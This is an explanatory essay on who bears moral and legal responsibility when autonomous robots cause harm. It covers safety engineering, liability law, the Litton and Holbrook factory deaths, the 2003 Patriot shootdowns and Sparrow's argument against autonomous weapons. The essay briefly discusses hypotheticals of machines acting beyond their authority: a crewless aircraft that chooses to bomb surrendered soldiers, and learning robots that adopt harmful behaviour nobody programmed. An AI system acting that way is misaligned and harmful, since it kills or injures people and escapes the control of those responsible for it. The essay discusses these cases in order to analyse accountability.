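# Who is responsible when autonomous robots are unsafe or cannot be controlled

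## Safety, control and responsibility: the basic ideas

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a human directing each action. Examples include driverless taxis, some warehouse vehicles, some weapons and the small wheeled machines that carry groceries along pavements. Such robots sometimes hurt people, and it is then harder than usual to decide who was careless and who should pay, because the movement that did the harm may not have been any person's action.

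Knowing who is responsible may matter to the public as well as to the victims. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), written by engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, predicts that the public will trust autonomous systems only if someone can work out whom to hold morally responsible for the harm they do. Only experiments can show whether people really think this way.

In an invented example, a supermarket delivers groceries with a six-wheeled robot that it bought from a manufacturer. The robot weighs 60 kilograms when loaded and travels at 2 metres per second, a little faster than a brisk walk. An employee in an office watches it and seven other robots on screens. A woman steps out of a doorway and the robot runs into her, and she falls and breaks her hip.

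### Remove the hazard, guard against it, warn about it

Engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. They judge risk by both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They reduce risk in a fixed order, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) sets out in a draft revision of ISO 12100, its general standard for designing machines.

Inherently safe design comes first. It removes a hazard itself, for example by limiting force or speed, so that safety does not depend on guards, warnings or human vigilance. ISO also counts design changes that only reduce the risk, provided they need no guard or protective device. Making the delivery robot slower or lighter would reduce the energy of its collision with the woman, which is half the robot's mass times the square of its speed, or ½ × 60 × 2² = 120 joules. At 1 metre per second it would have hit her with 30 joules,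 or 15 if it also weighed half as much, and she might have kept her footing.

The next step is to add guards and protective devices for hazards that the designer cannot reasonably remove. Nobody can fence off a robot on a public pavement, so it needs devices such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes or a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. Safe design and protective measures can be hard to tell apart. Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, classes fitting a robot arm with motors too weak to crush anyone as inherently safe design, but limiting the arm's force through its control system as a protective measure. Both arms may push equally gently in normal operation, but if the control system fails, only the arm with weak motors is still harmless.

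Warnings, instructions and training come last. For the delivery robot, that might mean a flag, a beeper and a manual for supermarket staff. ISO does not let a manufacturer offer these in place of the earlier steps. It ranks the steps this way because a safe feature of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated" and users may ignore instructions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses the same ranking and requires manufacturers to apply the steps "in the order given". According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, that regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For machines whose behaviour evolves as they operate, the regulation also requires that the control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times.

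The first step may still not be enough, because making a machine safer can make it less useful. A lighter, slower robot delivers fewer groceries, and a car that could not hurt anyone would be of little use as a car. Makers of automated cars can restrict them to mapped districts or certain stretches of motorway, but Burton and colleagues point out that every such restriction gives up some of the car's intended function. Controlling the remaining hazard then depends on software that has to recognise people. Burton and colleagues give an example of how fragile this recognition can be. A system might rate an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian, then in the next frame as 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign, though a person could see no difference between the two images.

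### Why vigilance is the weakest protection

When design and safeguards leave a risk, having someone supervise the machine is tempting. VTT, a Finnish research centre, reproduces a definition that lists supervision, working procedures and permits among the measures for the machine's user to organise. The supermarket employee watching the screens is an example of such supervision.

By watching the robot, the employee can make a collision less likely but not less severe, since the robot carries 120 joules whether or not anyone is looking. Even this requires paying attention for hours while almost nothing happens. People are poor at this, and the European Union tells machine designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A better robot may even make the job harder, because the employee has less to see and less reason to keep looking.

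People also come to rely on machines that are usually right. Burton and colleagues describe this problem using the example of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. A doctor who works out an independent opinion each time gets little use from the software, while one who accepts its recommendations blindly is no longer checking them. Burton and colleagues expect busy doctors to drift towards accepting the recommendations.

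Vigilance can also fail without stopping the robot. Under the European rules, a protective device must be built so that the loss of one of its components stops the moving parts or prevents them from starting. A broken scanner should therefore stop the delivery robot, but an employee's glance at a phone does not, and the supermarket may not learn of the lapse until someone is hurt. Training cannot make up for such lapses either, because the woman in the doorway was not a user of the robot, so she received no training and had no reason to read its manual.

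### Approving, supervising and being absent

Human control is a person's real ability to understand, direct and stop a machine in time to prevent harm. How much control a person has depends largely on their role in each of the machine's actions.

Writers on automation often describe a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". A person in the loop approves every action before it happens. For example, the delivery robot might wait at each kerb until the employee looks at the camera picture and presses "cross". A person on the loop supervises, so the robot crosses by itself but the employee can step in. When the person is out of the loop, nobody is watching and perhaps nobody is able to intervene. These labels describe the person's role rather than how much control they have. An employee who approves four hundred crossings a day from a blurred picture has the final word on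 each one but may still have very little control.

For road vehicles the usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that publishes standards for the motor industry.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
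| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | May stop watching the road, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and copes with its own failures | Need not be there |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Need not be there |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system, and no human needs to watch the road while it operates within its set conditions. The border between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for questions of blame. Even if a Level 2 car steers and brakes faultlessly for an hour, the person in the seat is still the driver and has to watch the road. The levels describe how the human and the system divide the work, not how well the system does its share. Burton and colleagues count driverless delivery vehicles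 among the likely forms of Level 4, so the supermarket's robot would belong roughly there if it were a road vehicle.

Many machines also have a stop button, but it gives control only if someone presses it in time. The ISO definition that VTT quotes describes an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off. Suppose the woman steps out 1.5 metres ahead of the robot. At 2 metres per second, it reaches her in three quarters of a second. The employee, if looking at the right one of eight screens, might need a second and a half to notice her, understand the danger and press the button. By then an unobstructed robot would have covered 3 metres and its brakes would only be starting to work, so even a working button would not prevent the injury to her hip.

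European Union rules do not require a manufacturer to fit an emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. Any emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Stopping can also create a new danger, as when a robot obeys its supervisor's command and halts on a tram line. Debates about weapons have produced a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, which requires that a machine's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it and is responsible for it.

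### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

A person who contributes to harm is not necessarily to blame for it. A tradition going back to Aristotle sets two conditions for moral responsibility, which Burton and colleagues state in a form that suits cases involving machines. The control condition requires that the person had relevant control over the action, so that it reflected what they intended or wanted. The knowledge condition requires that they understood the action and its likely consequences. Someone who fails either condition does not deserve blame, but ignorance does not excuse a person whose own negligence caused it.

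The conditions work fairly well for deciding who is responsible for the accident. If the employee saw the woman in time to stop the robot but let it run on to save a minute, the employee had both control and knowledge. The manufacturer's engineers also had both if they knew that the scanner missed people in doorways and shipped it anyway. If they did not know because they had never tested it near a doorway, their ignorance was their own doing. An employee who was dealing with trouble on another screen is less to blame, and some of the blame shifts to whoever decided that one person could watch eight robots.

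Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual marks the transfer of responsibility to the operator because it lists what the machine will do, which lets the operator predict and control it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

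Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement because programmers gradually lose control over them. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program, explain it and find the error. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only infer what it has learned by running tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, reduces the programmer's control further when the machine keeps learning in use. Its behaviour continues to change after testing, and making errors is part of how it learns. As the programmer's control shrinks, the machine's surroundings determine more of its behaviour.

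Operators also cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or that acts too fast for them to follow. Matthias accepted that a manufacturer may know statistics, for example that nearly all machines of a type perform close to their best, but he did not think this settled who is responsible for a particular error.

One of Matthias's examples resembles the supermarket's case. He imagined an advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold as a toy, which learns that galloping saves its battery. It gallops round the flat and injures a child. Nobody at Sony programmed the gallop, and the parents did not choose it. Similarly, the delivery robot might learn over several months that keeping close to the shopfronts shortens its trips, a rule that the engineers never wrote and the employee never heard of. On Matthias's view, nobody involved meets either the control condition or the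 knowledge condition. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being morally responsible for it. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap. Other philosophers have disputed whether the gap exists at all.

### What a victim or a prosecutor must prove

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. Lawyers have reason to separate them because courts can order people to pay on grounds that have little to do with blame. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, so courts cannot order a robot to pay, and a claim has to be made against a person or a company. English law is a convenient model for how such claims might work since,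 as Burton and colleagues note, the American, Australian and Singaporean law of civil wrongs has the same basic structure.

Negligence is the most widely used ground for a claim. The injured woman must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury. She might sue the employee for not watching, the supermarket for choosing or maintaining the robot badly, or the manufacturer for poor design or testing. Burton and colleagues think a claimant would rarely be able to prove carelessness by a supermarket that followed the manufacturer's instructions.

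She has less to prove under vicarious liability, which is an employer's liability for its staff. She must prove that an employee committed a civil wrong, such as negligence, and that the wrong was closely connected with the job, but not that the supermarket itself did anything wrong. If the employee at the screens was careless, the supermarket is liable however good its training and rosters were.

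Product liability is a producer's legal duty to compensate for harm caused by a defective product. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the woman must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, though American courts use other tests for design defects. A defect can be hard to prove if the robot met its regulator's safety standards. It can also be hard to prove if everyone knows that such robots are dangerous, because the public is then entitled to expect less safety from them.

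The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose only after it supplied the robot, which is a problem for a victim injured because of something the robot learned later. It has another if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have let a producer discover the defect. In 2019 Burton and colleagues also doubted that the Act covered software delivered over the internet.

Strict liability is liability that does not require proof of carelessness. Product liability under the 1987 Act is strict, and so is an employer's liability for its staff, in the sense that the employer itself need not have been careless. Alexander and colleagues mention a much older kind, the liability of owners for harm done by their animals, which may be a useful comparison for a machine that moves by itself. Under strict liability, the victim must still prove the harm, its cause and whatever else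 the rule requires, such as a defect or an employee's wrong.

Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, contrasts criminal punishment, which is aimed at the offender, with civil remedies, which take account of what the victim has suffered. In a criminal case, the state brings the prosecution and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant need only show that her version is more likely than not. The prosecutor must usually also prove a more serious kind of fault, such as intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A prosecution for the broken hip is unlikely, because criminal law seldom applies to unintended injuries that are not fatal. If the woman had died, an English prosecutor could have considered a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires proof of carelessness bad enough to deserve punishment.

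### Paying without blame, and blame without payment

If a supermarket courier pushing a handcart had carelessly run into the woman, she could have claimed against the supermarket, which is liable for its staff. She cannot claim on that basis when a robot hits her, because only a legal person can commit a civil wrong and a robot is not one. This is how Burton and colleagues explain the liability gap, in which a victim cannot obtain compensation because no person or company meets the legal conditions for having to pay. Claims against the manufacturer fill part of the gap, but they are hard to prove. The gap is widest where nobody supervises the robot, because a victim could rely on the wrong of an employee who supervised it carelessly.

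They also see a bad incentive here. A business that replaces its couriers with robots reduces its exposure to claims at the expense of the people it injures, even if the robots are more dangerous than the couriers were. They propose a statute that would treat the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user pay.

Such a statute would close the liability gap but not the responsibility gap. If the robot had learned by itself to keep close to the shopfronts, and Matthias is right about such cases, nobody would deserve blame for the woman's hip injury. The supermarket would still pay for it, much as it would have paid for harm caused by a careless courier whom it had chosen and trained well.

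The reverse can happen too. Suppose the manufacturer's managers knew that the robot would occasionally hit somebody at a doorway, and sold it anyway. They had both control and knowledge, so there is a fair case for blaming them. Yet Burton and colleagues explain that a negligence claim in England fails if there is real demand for a product, it is as safe as its maker could make it at reasonable cost, and its danger is not far out of proportion to its social benefits. If the danger was also common knowledge, the robot may not count as defective either. The woman would then have nobody to claim against, even though she knew whom to blame.

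## A worker killed by a storage robot at Ford, 1979

On 25 January 1979, a machine that stored metal castings killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The machine was five storeys high. One-ton carts ran through it on rubber wheels, using mechanical arms to put castings on shelves and take them off. According to testimony reported in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the system had been giving workers what seemed to be wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, so someone asked Williams to climb up and fetch parts himself. His family's lawyers said the machine had also been working too slowly.

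Williams climbed into the racks while the carts were still running, and one cart's arm hit him in the head. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) differs on some details. The court wrote that he went up to the third level to investigate a malfunction and that a cart crushed him from behind on 26 January. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, adds that the machine kept working and that nobody found Williams for 30 minutes.

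According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams's family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, said that the storage area had a lockout system, which keeps a machine switched off while someone is inside, and that Ford let Williams enter without using it. Both claims could be true, because a lockout protects people only if somebody applies it, and the carts evidently did not stop when Williams climbed onto the shelves without it.

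The museum calls Williams the first human killed by a robot. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a different death as the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States. The accounts may conflict because of different views on whether an automated storage system counts as a robot.

### Why the family sued Litton and not Ford

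Under workers' compensation, an employer or its insurer pays for injuries at work without proof that the employer was careless. In return, the worker usually cannot sue the employer. This restriction, called the exclusive remedy rule, does not protect the company that made the machine, so Williams's widow, Sandra, sued Litton. She alleged that the company had designed and built the system carelessly and had failed to warn her husband of foreseeable dangers.

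In August 1983 a jury took two and a half hours to find Litton liable for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, a promise about a product's quality that the law reads into a sale. It awarded $10 million. A Litton spokesman called the sum excessive and said, "Our equipment was not at fault." Litton later settled for less, though popular accounts tend to mention only the $10 million award. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) records the settlement but does not give the figure. In the settlement, Litton did not admit that it was negligent or that the verdict was right.

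Litton then tried to get the money back from Ford. It said Ford had broken promises to train its employees on the system and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim without deciding whether this was true, because making Ford reimburse Litton would have revived the liability that the compensation statute had abolished. An employer can take on that liability by expressly agreeing to it, but in the court's view a promise to train workers is not such an agreement. The exclusive remedy rule also prevented Litton from making Ford contribute a share.

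The compensation rule kept Ford out of the dispute, so no court decided how much of the blame was Ford's. The case has little in common with the responsibility gap that Matthias described. There is no sign that the machine had learned anything, and people at both companies could have foreseen that a man on the shelves would be in the carts' way, so there were plausible candidates for blame.

### Fences, gates and padlocks

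Engineers responded to such accidents by keeping people and moving robots apart. A fence surrounds the space the robot can reach, and its gate has an interlock, a switch that cuts the robot's power when the gate opens. Before maintenance, a worker also carries out a lockout, typically by switching off the machine's energy supply and attaching a padlock so that nobody can restart it. In the order of safety measures described earlier, the fence and interlock are protective devices, whereas the lockout is only a procedure.

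Workers soon found ways around the fences. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. Unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada went over it and then accidentally started the robot. His colleagues did not know they could stop it by opening the fence. In 1984, an American die-casting operator bypassed an interlocked entrance by crossing a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

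Separation has a more basic weakness because robots jam and somebody has to go in to free them. Layne examined 41 robot-related deaths, and the records of 24 mentioned maintenance. Seventeen of those records gave the type of maintenance, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence protects people who have no reason to go inside much better than it protects the technician. Layne still considers guarded areas, with a complete power shutdown and lockout for non-routine work, the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional industrial robots.

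The American standard for industrial robot safety, R15.06, dates from 1982. The main international standard is ISO 10218, whose current edition appeared in 2025. According to Posch, Part 1 covers the robot itself and is for robot manufacturers, while Part 2 covers complete systems and how to integrate robots into them. The standard also covers applications in which robots work beside people without fences. A separate part for complete systems makes sense because a well-made robot can still kill someone if the production line around it is badly arranged.

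### Wanda Holbrook climbs a wall

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. She died there on 7 July 2015, on an assembly line that had far more protection than the storage racks at Flat Rock. The fullest account is in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan.

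The line had six enclosed zones. The walls between them came partway down during production so that robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a technician pressed a button outside its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls. When a light turned green, the technician opened the door and put a tagged lock on it to keep it from closing. The other zones kept running.

That day a robot in zone 150 reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a welded hitch. The hitch was out of line and the robot could not lift it, so it stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150, but she had to be in zone 140 to guide the arm free. The procedure was to leave and enter through zone 140's door. For unknown reasons she climbed over the wall, which was only 37 inches (94 centimetres) higher than a platform in front of it. Because she had not used the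 door, zone 140 still had power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.

The court could not establish exactly what happened next. It appears that once Holbrook had moved the arm, the sensors in zone 140 wrongly registered an empty fixture. A 4-millimetre shift in the part was enough to cause this error. A robot from zone 130 then brought in another hitch and crushed her head, and the robots in zone 140 tried to weld the new part.

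Law360's case timeline, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, describes the machine as a "wayward robot" that had allegedly been badly designed, built and tested. But placing hitches in zone 140 was the robot's ordinary job. The sensors gave it a false signal, and the safeguards for zone 140 took effect only if a person used the door.

Within hours of the accident, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any door shut down the whole line, or at least all three zones involved. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door, so this change would probably have saved her even though she climbed the wall.

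### Which firms the courts let go

Holbrook's widower, William, sued several companies in March 2017. By September 2021 only two of them remained in the case.

| Company | Connection with the line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ventra Ionia | Employed Holbrook | Not sued; paid workers' compensation |
| A robot maker | None of its machines were involved | Court dismissed it in August 2019 |
| Two FANUC companies | FANUC supplied the robots | Left the case by agreement in June 2021 |
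| Flex-N-Gate | Ventra's affiliate; ordered the line | Court dismissed it in September 2021 |
| Prodomax | Designed, built and installed the line | Product liability claims could continue |

William Holbrook argued that the line should have had from the start the program it received after his wife's death. He wanted to bring this as an ordinary negligence claim because Michigan's product liability statute caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled that the software was itself a product, or at least part of one, so the statute and its cap applied. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a law firm's commentary, notes that courts have largely declined to treat software as a product and that this decision may be an outlier. The ruling limited what Holbrook could claim, although people often assume that treating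 software as a product helps victims.

The ruling freed Flex-N-Gate, which both sides agreed was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under the statute. Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line, and her widower accepted that she had. But in Michigan, misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's defence failed because its engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones, which showed that the company had foreseen such a climb.

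The test also covers misuse that a manufacturer should have foreseen, so leaving out safety walls would gain it little, though it may seem unfair to use a wall as evidence against the company that installed it. The judge left open the possibility that the line was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, so the ruling did not establish that the design was defective. Law360 lists no later development.

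### What each company stood to lose

Ventra disputed the compensation, even though it did not require proof of fault. The company paid William Holbrook until April 2016, then stopped, saying that his wife had been acting outside the scope of her employment. It later settled for $125,000, according to an earlier opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports that the federal workplace safety regulator fined Ventra $7,000 after finding that it was not using lockout when she entered.

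These sums are small beside the $10 million verdict against Litton, which was never paid in full. Compensation records from Ohio suggest that Ventra's case was not a one-off. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims. Only one was for a death, and it cost $154,863. The six claims for permanent total disability cost an average of $677,737, so a robot that kills a worker may cost the compensation system much less than one that leaves a worker unable to work again. One death is weak evidence, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

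Compensation gives employers some reason to prevent accidents. They or their insurers pay even when nobody can prove carelessness, and the Ohio claims totaled $8.3 million. The incentive is weakest for rare, fatal accidents, where the compensation payment is far below what a jury might award. The employer also trains the technicians, enforces the lockout and gains output when the rest of a line keeps running during repairs.

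The manufacturer may have to pay for harm that its customer's carelessness helped to cause, and it cannot recover the money by relying on the customer's promises. This gives it a good reason to design machines that stay safe when the customer breaks those promises, though Michigan's cap on damages weakens that incentive somewhat. The manufacturer can also insist on a contract in which the customer expressly agrees to reimburse it, but a supplier may struggle to get such a term from a company the size of Ford.

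The rule puts most of the pressure on the company that can change the design. This works fairly well when a design change would remove the danger, as new programming probably would have for Holbrook, but less well when safety depends on how the factory is run day to day. The company running the factory has the least to lose from a lawsuit.

### Counting the deaths

Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017, which is the best available count. Layne searched a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand, and thinks the search probably missed some deaths. In 32 cases, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015 from researchers at the National Institute for Occupational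 Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne also worked. Layne's count is smaller despite covering two more years, but it has a published method and is the one researchers now use. Suresh and colleagues cited it in 2026, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024) still listed it as a source after an update in October 2026.

The 41 deaths average about 1.6 a year, with little change over the period. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, so the risk per robot may well have fallen, although a worldwide figure cannot prove this for American factories. In Ohio, yearly injury claims involving robots fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think that better safety standards and technology contributed, but they cannot separate these effects from other causes, including the threat of lawsuits, with their data.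 Thirty-four of the deaths involved stationary robots, which a factory can usually fence off, and seven involved mobile ones.

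## Patriot missile batteries and autonomous weapons

Factories protect people from robots mainly by keeping the two apart. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army could not keep allied aircraft away from its Patriot batteries, because the aircraft had to fly home through airspace the batteries were defending. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers that fire missiles at enemy missiles and aircraft. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

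In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of working on such systems as an army psychologist. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else was flying. Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots had to stop ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to direct each step.

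### A minute to identify a Tornado

Before three in the morning, local time, the Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes what happened next.

Patriot's computer compares an object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for each kind of threat, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them.

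The battery then checked whether the object was friendly. Coalition aircraft carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which replies to a radio signal with a code. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, most likely because its device had lost power, and the cockpit instruments might not have shown the fault. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded those into the battery's equipment. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

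The crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, now saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

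They also had little chance of getting a second opinion. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means without its usual links to other units and does not refer to how much the computer did.

### An order to get ready

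After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Eleven days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala. A battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre accepted the report. A second battery, nearer the front, then also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the other people involved "increasingly confident". Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed.

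The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The Washington Post reported that the centre had ordered a launch, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as saying that it "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's account. The investigators also found that the centre had broken the procedures for giving that order.

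The two accidents therefore involved different kinds of control. The Patriot crew chose to fire at the Tornado, though on bad information, whereas Hawley's account is that nobody chose to fire at the F/A-18. In his account, the safeguard that commanders had added after the first accident triggered the second.

### Why the crews trusted the computer

The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The nature of the work also made it harder for crews to check the system. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

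Some people in the Army had reason to expect problems with Patriot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the findings were never included in operators' training. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley himself had warned the Army in 1992 to be cautious with the automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

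Trusting the computer would have made more sense in the war that Patriot's designers had expected, with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in Iraq against some 41,000 coalition sorties. American Patriot units fired on only eleven targets in the whole campaign, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft, shot down by mistake. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 sorties, but a crew that saw the symbol for a missile had much less reason to believe it than this rate suggests.

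The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused coalition forces damage or loss of life. It recommended more operator control, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also said that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

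### Who answered for the deaths

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules and not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force inquiry listed eight contributing factors, and Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

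In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so it is unclear whether the director was ever reprimanded.

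Unlike Robert Williams's widow, who sued Litton, the families had little prospect of suing a manufacturer. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people who died when a US warship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. An American appeals court rejected their claims, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct authorised force.

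### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly answer for what they did. He imagined an aircraft with no crew that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It makes no targeting error. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

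1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's choices, because they neither control nor can predict them.
3. The commander who deploys the weapon cannot fairly answer for them either, because the weapon selects its own targets.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish a machine.
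5. There are no other candidates.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Patriot only partly tests this argument, because its software followed fixed rules and its errors were unintended. But it does show how well the premises hold for a weapon that armies already use.

The premise about programmers is weak, because people chose the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and could have worked out in advance how many friendly aircraft would meet them. A senior Royal Air Force source told FlightGlobal that many would. Sparrow accepts that a manufacturer can pass responsibility to users by warning them of a weapon's limits. But Hawley found that Patriot's users either never heard about the misclassification or did little about it. The blame therefore belongs either to the people who failed to pass on the test results or to those who received them and failed to act.

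Commanders also had some control. After 22 March they knew that a battery could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but they kept the automatic mode on. The premise better fits the tactical director, who gave an order without understanding what it would do. Punishing only the director would have come close to creating a moral crumple zone, where an operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

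The premise about the machine is plainly true of Patriot. But the premise that there are no other candidates for responsibility looks false, because the inquiries named failures by people who neither wrote the software nor commanded the batteries, including those who trained the crews and those who planned the aircraft's routes without considering where the batteries could fire.

Sparrow defends the remaining requirement, that someone be able to answer for the deaths, as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. His premise requires only that someone could fairly be held responsible, so the lack of punishment after the Patriot deaths does not by itself make the use of Patriot unjust. The premise is still demanding, because soldiers also die when a carefully made and properly inspected shell explodes too early, and few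 people would call a war unjust for that reason.

### Could someone accept the blame?

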